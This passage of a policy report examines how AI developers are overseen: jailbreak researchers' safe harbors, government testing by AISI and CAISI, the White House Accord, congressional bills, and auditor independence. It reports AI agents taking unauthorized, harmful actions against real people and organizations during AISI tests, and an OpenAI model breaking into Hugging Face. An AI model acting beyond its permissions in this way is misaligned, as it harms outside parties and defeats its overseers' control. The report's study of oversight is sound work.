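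The headline also linked the problem to Anthropic, although the flaws were in software from several suppliers and the researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. The threat of publication works best against a company that would suffer from the bad press and can fix the flaws. With a shared standard, the company that gets the bad press may not be the one that can fix them.

The private report and the outside coordinator both work well for AI models, but the fixed deadline for full publication does not. A coordinator is more useful when five companies need the same information on the same day. A more workable deadline would have the researcher publish on day 30 which models are affected, how serious the flaw is and what each developer has done so far, but hold back the prompts until better defenses exist. Customers could then judge the risk, and developers would still feel pressure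 to act. Anthropic already makes a similar exception when it negotiates a separate timeline for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. Other researchers could not check a claim without the prompts, so the coordinator would need the skill to reproduce the flaw.

### Misuse and bad-faith claimants

Developers have a good reason to suspend the accounts of people who ask for dangerous material. A criminal and a researcher may type the same prompt, and a safe harbor could give the criminal an excuse. Longpre and colleagues try to prevent this by protecting only people who follow established disclosure practice, which excludes criminals who report nothing. But the developer can tell whether someone followed that practice only afterward, when a criminal may already have the material.

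Registering researchers before they test would reduce the problem. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers could let universities or other trusted institutions vouch for researchers, and could offer a proper appeal to anyone they suspend. Registration favors people affiliated with a university, though, and some of the best jailbreakers are amateurs. An appeal helps amateurs too, but it may take too long for a student whose thesis is due in a month.

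A developer can also agree not to ban researchers for dangerous requests, such as one for a pathogen's design, while leaving its filters on and refusing to answer. For the most dangerous subjects, researchers can report that the model gave a usable answer without keeping or publishing it. A safe harbor could require this. Cathedral says it similarly kept its access to data to a minimum.

Another worry is that people will claim to be researchers to extract money or attention. Demanding payment for keeping quiet is extortion, and no safe harbor needs to cover it. Self-promotion is more common and harder to deal with. Cathedral benefited from publicity, but the weaknesses it found were real, and Anthropic closed them. A rule that protected only people with nothing to gain would exclude most of the security industry.

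Conduct is a better test than motive because most questions about it can be answered from records. The test is whether the researcher took only the data needed to prove the flaw, deleted it afterward, reported everything and left time for a repair. Failing to disclose its full activity would then count against Cathedral, but its commercial interests would not. Someone independent would still have to examine the evidence, and the developer would have to agree to this before knowing who the next intruder would be.

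Developers could also object that a safe harbor will bring them the same flood of mistaken reports that Stenberg now receives. The objection is fair for bounties, which give people a reason to submit anything that might pay. It is weaker for a safe harbor, which only requires the developer not to sue or ban people. The developer does not have to pay for a poor report, or even answer it. Anthropic's disclosure schedule excludes AI-generated findings that no human has reviewed, and a developer could reasonably set the same condition for the reports it receives.

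## Governments as a party: testing institutes and the White House Accord

An outside researcher can threaten to publish a flaw, and an evaluator such as METR can refuse to let a developer use its name. A government has stronger options, such as passing a law, blocking an export or canceling a contract, so a developer that turns away government testers has to consider how the state might respond. But the government bodies that test AI models today mostly do so at the developers' invitation, much as METR does.

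### Testing by invitation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that developers trust the institute to switch off the filters that normally block misuse, so that it can measure what a model can do without them.

Developers can also deny a government institute access to their models. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given similar American organizations access. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, and it had not explained why. British officials saw a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies, although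 OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release that summer.

So a developer can refuse a test and release the model anyway. A developer's options once testing has begun are less clear. AISI's incident report does not give the terms of its agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI, including whether either company may stop a test halfway, review a draft or ask the institute to keep a finding confidential.

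The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump told agencies to design a broader framework, under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using the framework as a mandatory license, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

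The White House went over the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. Goryachev (2026) reports in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that the framework provides for confidentiality and includes a classified threshold. The administration did not publish it, so participating developers can know terms that the public does not. In September, a group of advocacy organizations asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

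### How voluntary the American tests are

The US government also has powers beyond those in its testing agreements. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to suspend access to them. It lifted the controls by the end of the month. Around the same time, OpenAI released a model to a small group of partners instead of the general public at the government's request. In July the administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy group, argues that this nominally voluntary process amounts to government approval of releases.

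The bargaining model shows why the label matters less than the powers behind it. Suppose again that an agreement is worth 10 and the developer would get 6 without it, so the developer ends with 8 and the tester with 2. If the government can impose a loss of 4 on a developer that refuses, at no cost to itself, the developer's outside option falls to 2. Cooperation now adds 8, which the two sides split equally, so the developer gets 6 and the tester's share doubles to 4, even though no law requires a test.

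Britain has much less power over when an American company releases a model. That may help explain why Anthropic showed Mythos 5.1 to American testers but not British ones. The June export controls could also have made the company wary of sending a powerful model abroad.

This kind of pressure is hard for outsiders to check. In August, senators asked the administration which legal powers it meant to use, which agencies and officials made the decisions, and whether independent experts could take part (Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). A developer that does not know the answers may agree to terms the government could not legally impose. A developer on good terms with the White House may also face lighter demands.

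### Who disclosed the Mythos 5 incident

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff discovered that AI agents in one of its tests had taken harmful, unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour. It attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence that the actions had caused real harm.

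AISI told the public about the incident on August 4, a week after the discovery. It had already notified GitHub, the code-sharing platform involved, and contacted other affected parties. Anthropic responded the same day that it looked forward to working with the institute "to learn more about this incident" while it investigated on its own, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The next day, ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still gathering details from AISI. Anthropic apparently did not yet have all of the evidence, and it did not specify in either statement which records it had seen.

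AISI held the records in this case because it had run the models on its own systems, so Anthropic had to ask for them. Anthropic could dispute AISI's account but could not delay it by being slow to hand over logs. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, OpenAI held the records and METR had to keep asking for more. Where a test takes place can therefore matter as much as what the agreement allows the tester to publish.

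Also on August 4, OpenAI announced that Irregular, a private company that tests its models, had found a similar incident. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations about tests with internet access. Testing agreements need to settle who is responsible for containing the model, though their secrecy terms usually get more attention.

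AISI admitted that it had deliberately left internet access open, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had sometimes set up the task incorrectly. These admissions make its account more believable, but the institute was still investigating its own mistakes. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but the two had not yet agreed on its scope.

AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on October 23. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic had replayed the test from a particular point in the transcript, so by then it had at least part of the record. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 repeated the behavior far more often than three other models did, a result unfavorable to its own product.

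Four weeks after the August disclosure, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's test. Nothing public establishes that Anthropic was punishing the institute, and the October analyses suggest that the two were still working together. But whatever Anthropic's reason was, AISI now knows that it can lose access, and it will have to weigh that risk before its next unfavorable disclosure.

### What six companies promised the White House

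On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Leaders of several other companies, including Microsoft, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

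The accord is about a page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments, under which each company will:

- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
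- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the controls work
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal and external reviewers

The accord originally had no deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced some on December 3, after officials met the six companies. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to announce by then how they will put the internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The wording for the board committee is softer. Each company "will aim" to have it meet by that same day to review compliance.

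Because the auditor arrives a month before the standards, a company and its auditor may have to agree on the scope, fee and length of the work before either knows what the auditor will be checking against. The companies will also help write the standards, because the accord has them meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

| Term | What the public knows | What remains unspecified |
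|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Each company hires its own, and the government does not appoint one | What makes an auditor independent, and who can reject a poor choice |
| Payment | "Hire" implies that the company pays | The fee, and whether it depends on future work |
| Scope | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Which models, records and dates the auditor may examine |
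| Publication | Auditors report to a committee of the board | Whether the public sees anything, and what the company may redact |
| Default | No legal penalty | Who decides that a company has defaulted, and what happens next |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* confirms that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The contracts between the companies and their auditors could fill many of these gaps, but the accord does not require anyone to publish them. A company could meet the December deadline with an auditor that reports only to the company's board and sees only the documents the company selects.

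A company that breaks the accord risks mostly its reputation. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In the accord, the companies promised to carry out the measures whether or not a law required them, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. A company that broke its promise would strengthen the case for such a law, which might concern the other five companies more than the one at fault.

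Still, a public promise helps the auditor somewhat. In the example above, if breaking the promise would reduce the developer's payoff by 2, the developer's outside option falls from 6 to 4 and the auditor's share rises from 2 to 3. Under a legal requirement, the auditor's share would be 5.

The deadlines could be more valuable than the promise. A company that names its auditor in advance will find it harder to stay silent about the findings, and if five of the companies name auditors in January and the sixth does not, journalists will ask why. But the reported milestones only require the companies to hire auditors, not to name them publicly.

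The president's AI task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on October 4, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due around February 1, the day after the deadline for minimum standards. It would be a natural place to record which companies had kept their promises, although the task force has no stated duty to do so.

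### Bills that would end the right to refuse

Members of Congress have made three main proposals to oversee the most advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who does the testing and how much a developer must prove before it can use a model.

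The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June draft that would have required large developers to retain a verifier certified by CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Under that draft, verifiers would have reported to CAISI at least twice a year. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a state or federal attorney general could have gone to court if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release.

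Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It too relies on independent verification organizations for the tests. In September, before introducing the bill, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that putting independent monitors inside AI companies was a good idea and that the law should require it of every company.

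The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or offer them to customers. Models would have to meet government standards. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, also propose civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). They released a discussion draft on December 2.

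Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan on November 30 that resembles the SAFE AI Act in several ways. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development overall. For testing, government agencies or organizations they license would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. After a defined administrative process, the government could block a model's release, internal use or training. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, adds that developers would disclose serious incidents publicly but could share sensitive material only with evaluators or regulators.

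| Arrangement | Who examines the developer | Could the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal review under the June order | Government agencies | Yes on paper, at the risk of export controls or other pressure |
| White House Accord | An auditor the developer hires | Yes, by breaking a voluntary promise |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organizations | Probably not, though it would face no binding federal safety standard |
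| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Not if it wanted to release the model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | No, even for internal use |
| Amodei's plan | Agencies or licensed organizations, plus embedded evaluators | No, even for internal use or training |

Internal use matters because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not have applied to it. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap, even though he introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Mythos 5 incident would also fall outside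 the bill, because it happened during a test.

A developer that must accept some evaluator may still be able to refuse a particular one. The SAFE AI Act would largely remove this choice, because a company could not replace the government's evaluators with more agreeable ones. If a developer can choose among licensed verifiers, it can still pick an agreeable one. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed in a June policy framework that every large developer hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it, and that a rating and assignment system prevent "evaluator shopping".

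Developers can also comply with a law while telling evaluators very little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its own scaling policy alongside it. He worries that a company could treat a mandatory risk report the same way, writing one document to satisfy the law and basing its real decisions on another. An auditor would need access to both documents to detect this.

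None of these proposals will affect the accord's first deadlines. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even a bill passed in January 2027 would not fully apply until the middle of 2028. Passing one will also be hard. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects Democrats to hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, so they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override the veto.

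### Regulatory capture

Critics from opposite political camps suspect that leading AI companies want rules they can control. The conservative blog Hot Air argues that Amodei's plan would give oversight of the whole industry to organizations tied to Anthropic by money and personal relationships. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that even if Amodei's concern is sincere, his company is currently winning the AI race and should not set the pace for everyone.

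Personal ties are a problem in a small field. Even METR, which refuses AI companies' money, helped design the kind of safety policy it now reviews. A ban on financial ties would not change how similarly evaluators and developers think. Congress could license evaluators from outside this circle, such as security firms and national laboratories, and have someone check the market regularly. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included such a check, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor, would report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the companies.

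Hot Air's argument shows that Anthropic might benefit from regulation, but not that the regulation would be bad. Amodei's plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is an odd request if the only aim is to hold back competitors. The capture objection is stronger against the accord, where the regulated companies choose the auditors and help write the standards with no regulator to overrule them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, says that more powerful models are harder to oversee (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). If so, weak terms agreed now would become less effective as models grow more powerful.

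Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control rather than slow its arrival. An audit cannot meet that demand because it can only establish whether a company is following existing rules.

### Leaks by embedded evaluators

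An evaluator with an employee's access could leak a company's plans or pass them to a rival or a foreign government. Zvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised in September, partly to protect their intellectual property.

The usual reply, that these companies already trust thousands of employees, works well for information most staff can see but poorly for the few secrets a company guards most closely. Those may include the training methods that an investigator would most want to examine. If 2,000 employees know something sensitive and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 86.5 percent, and adding ten equally trustworthy evaluators raises it only to 86.6 percent. If just 20 people know the secret, the same ten evaluators raise the chance from 2 percent to 3 percent.

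Government evaluators offer a partial answer because they can hold security clearances. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack both the clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews. But AISI's lapses during the Mythos 5 test suggest that clearances don't guarantee good security. Developers can also keep evaluators on company premises, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research, but this makes the evaluators' findings harder to recheck.

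Another drawback of embedding officials is that an engineer who would speak freely to a visiting researcher may say little to someone who can block the product she has worked on for a year. Whistleblower laws encourage the opposite, since many protect what an employee tells a government official but not what she tells a private evaluator.

### State secrecy

A government acting as the outside party can keep secrets too. It may learn that a model is dangerous and say nothing because disclosing the danger would help an attacker, embarrass officials or upset the stock market, or because it wants to use the dangerous capability itself. The confidential American framework makes this worse because the public cannot tell which models it covers or what a developer has to show.

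Supporters of government testing can answer that some findings are too dangerous to publish, but that an official with the power to act can still use them. That justifies withholding the findings, but not withholding which agency reviewed a model, under what legal authority, or whether it objected to the release. AISI published its account of the Mythos 5 incident in a week, so government testers can at least tell the public when something has gone wrong.

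Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small for systematic testing. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and would allow the developer to deploy it if the government missed the deadline. The deadline would protect companies from endless delay. But if the reviewers are short of staff and their work is secret, the public could not distinguish a model that passed from one that nobody finished checking. The agency could remove that doubt by publishing a one-word outcome for each review (approved, rejected or unfinished).

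## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor? Evidence from pollution, credit ratings and AI tests

Under the White House Accord, each AI company hires its own auditor and presumably pays it. Nobody appears to have measured how this arrangement affects findings about AI safety, but economists have measured its effects in other industries. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence, from a two-year randomized experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

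### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to both the factory and the regulator.

On paper the system had serious safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed inaccurate reports. The White House Accord, as published, has none of these rules.

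The safeguards did not work, and low audit prices may explain why. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. Factories wanted reports that showed them within the limits, and auditors who skipped the laboratory work could supply those most cheaply.

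### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Chance put 233 of them under a new system, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, so a plant could not withhold payment over a bad report.
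3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

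| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat readings showed that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors clustered their false figures just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less suspicion than an excellent result.

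The 29 percent in the last row is the difference between the 85 percent of readings that auditors reported as within the limit and the 56 percent that the colleges found to be within it. The new system reduced this difference by 23 percentage points. About 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues estimated a reduction of 19 points after adjusting for the kinds of plants that were missing.

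Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones, and screening auditors for good character would probably have achieved little.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) below that of the comparison group. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. If the most extreme readings are capped, the difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the worst plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

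The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where the plant was less than 50 percent over. An honest audit was therefore unlikely to lead to these penalties for a plant moderately over the limit.

### Why the experiment cannot show which change worked

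The sample was too small to test each element of the new system separately, so plants under it got all of them together. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the whole package, but not how much of that effect came from plants no longer choosing their auditor or from plants no longer paying the auditor.

The elements also depend on one another. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, auditors can win work by being lenient. If auditors are assigned at random but the fee is too low, they cannot afford to take the measurements. If the fee is higher but nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can keep the extra money and invent the figures as before.

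Some results hint at the separate effects of these changes. Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the first season, before accuracy affected their pay, so the other three changes must have had some effect. When accuracy pay began, the pollution they reported rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonus helped, if nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate soon after a college checked one of their readings.

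Both clues concern checking and rewarding accuracy. A government that copied only the central pool, as some proposals for AI audits would do, could not count on Gujarat's results.

### When borrowers began paying for bond ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment systems.

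Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap as a natural experiment. They compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. Anything that made companies safer or riskier in general should have affected both ratings, so a change in the difference between them points to S&P's new way of charging.

While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average increase was about 20 percent of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a category. That lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating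 or probably paid higher fees.

This effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat and harder to interpret. The engineering colleges could show that a pollution report was false, but a second agency's rating is only another opinion. S&P might have been too harsh before 1974 and more accurate afterward.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues for that interpretation. After the switch, the agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that charged investors, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. The paper's proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information. The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found does not rule this out, because private information may be most useful in rating the weaker companies that also have the most to gain from a better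 rating.

Later evidence about Moody's fits the information argument less well. In *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou found that Moody's ratings became more favorable than S&P's after Moody's sold shares to the public in 2000, especially for clients that posed greater conflicts of interest. They found little sign that the higher ratings were more informative. Issuers paid both agencies before and after the sale, so an auditor's owners can apparently affect its findings even when the source of its fees stays the same.

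Rating agencies can also be biased when investors pay them. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want these bonds but face rules that make low-rated ones expensive to hold, so they, like issuers, benefit from generous ratings. An AI evaluator that takes no money from developers may similarly face pressure from a donor or government agency with its own view of how dangerous AI is.

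### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that measures the abilities of AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, built it with more than 60 mathematicians and announced it in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned and paid for it, but the public did not know this. Although FrontierMath is not a safety audit, the contract behind it shows what a developer can obtain by paying for an outside measurement.

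The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it asked before the November announcement. It received permission only shortly before December 20, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and a score of about 25 percent on the test. Epoch AI then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

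That line left out the fact that OpenAI owned the problems and could see them. The public learned this in January 2025, after a contractor on the project complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong. Contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements and had been told not to discuss the problems even by email, so that no AI company could obtain them, but many did not know that OpenAI already had them.

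Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the post, saying that the contract had specifically prevented the group from disclosing the source of its funding and OpenAI's access to the data. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said the group should have negotiated harder. The contract only partly explains the lack of openness, because it allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI told some of them, but not systematically, and did not name the company.

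OpenAI owned all 300 problems it had commissioned. It had the questions and solutions for all except 50, which Epoch AI was holding back for independent tests, and it would get the questions for those 50 too. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that a test using them would not show how a model handles problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. A company that has a question can pay a mathematician to answer it. Besiroglu's reply also gave the impression that the 50 problems were ready, when Epoch AI was still working on them.

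Epoch AI was free to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI had also agreed not to train its models on the problems, though only verbally. Several commenters on the post pointed out that a developer could still benefit by testing many experimental models on them and keeping whichever methods scored best. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

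In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 percent, according to Gülen (2025), *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. The result proves little about OpenAI's access to the problems, because the released model was smaller than the one OpenAI had demonstrated in December, and the tests may have used different sets of problems, one with 180 and the other with 290, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money or access changed a score.

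Epoch AI mainly changed what it discloses. It contacted contributors individually and promised to tell future ones about industry funding and data access before they start. When it recruited mathematicians in 2025 for a harder set of problems, it said on the event's web page that OpenAI was paying and could see all the problems except a held-out set. Epoch AI now lists its work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and other companies in *Funders*, where it also commits to disclosing sponsorship and data access agreements.

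OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. But Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so it can probably refuse a developer's terms more easily now.

### How much of this applies to AI safety audits

The evidence from Gujarat depends on being able to tell when an auditor was wrong, which is harder for most of what an AI auditor has to judge.

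| Judgment | What could show that it was wrong | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A factory's pollution is within the limit | A second reading at the same outlet | The auditor's own samples |
| A company will repay its bond | Defaults, counted over many bonds and years | Public accounts and the issuer |
| A model can solve a share of a set of problems | A rerun with the same model and problems | The test's owner and the developer |
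| A model poses a very low risk of catastrophe | Often nothing, unless a catastrophe happens | Mostly the developer |

Even a test with fixed answers can be unreliable. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, together 42 percent of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The o3 dispute shows that rerunning a test also requires exactly the same model, which the developer may never release.

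A judgment of overall risk cannot be checked by taking a second measurement, as the engineering colleges did with pollution. In 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. If another evaluator had called the risk moderate, no measurement could have settled who was right. Paying auditors for accuracy would not help, because an auditor paid to match a second opinion would try to guess what the second evaluator would write.

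Some parts of a safety audit are much closer to a pollution reading. An auditor can check whether a developer ran a test it promised, whether a published summary matches the internal results, or how often a monitoring system catches planted attacks. A second auditor with the same access could repeat these checks, so the Gujarat method would suit them fairly well.

Auditors also need access to evidence. An auditor in Gujarat could take a sample from a plant's chimney, although the plant knew the date in advance and could run its filters that day. An AI auditor usually needs the developer to hand over the records. METR and Redwood Research took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, yet OpenAI at first gave them less than a third of the relevant records. Random assignment and a central fee would not have given them more.

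If the information argument about bond ratings also applies to AI, independence could reduce an auditor's access, because a developer may share more with an auditor it has chosen and pays. This worry is reasonable about the choice of auditor but weaker about payment, since METR has obtained some of the deepest access on record without taking fees. An assigned auditor with a legal right to the records would depend less on the developer's trust.

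Random assignment also works better in a large market. Dozens of audit firms competed in Gujarat, but only a few organizations can assess the most advanced AI models, and their skills differ. Random assignment could send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a company's network security. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as one surely would with an AI developer.

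The small market also makes it hard to test the question directly. Suppose AI auditors chosen by developers report good results 85 percent of the time and assigned auditors do so 56 percent of the time, the same gap as between reports and repeat readings in Gujarat. An experiment would need about 36 audits of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With one audit a year at each of the accord's six companies, that would take 12 years. A comparison of a chosen auditor and an assigned one judging the same model, like the comparison between Moody's and S&P, could start sooner. It would show whether their findings differ, but not which auditor was right.

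Finally, the plants in Gujarat cut their pollution where the regulator was likely to punish them, but the accord has no legal penalties. An accurate report might still persuade a company's board to act, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would. The moderately dirty plants, which had little punishment to fear, barely changed.

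## Proposed safeguards against distorted or concealed findings

Assigning auditors and paying them from a central pool would not by itself open a developer's records or make the findings public. The fullest plan for dealing with these problems together is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, published with more than 40 co-authors in January 2026. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that could be hired under the system they propose.

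### What auditors would examine

The proposed auditors would check whether a developer's safety claims are true, and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. They would cover four kinds of risk:

- people misusing AI systems, for example for cyberattacks
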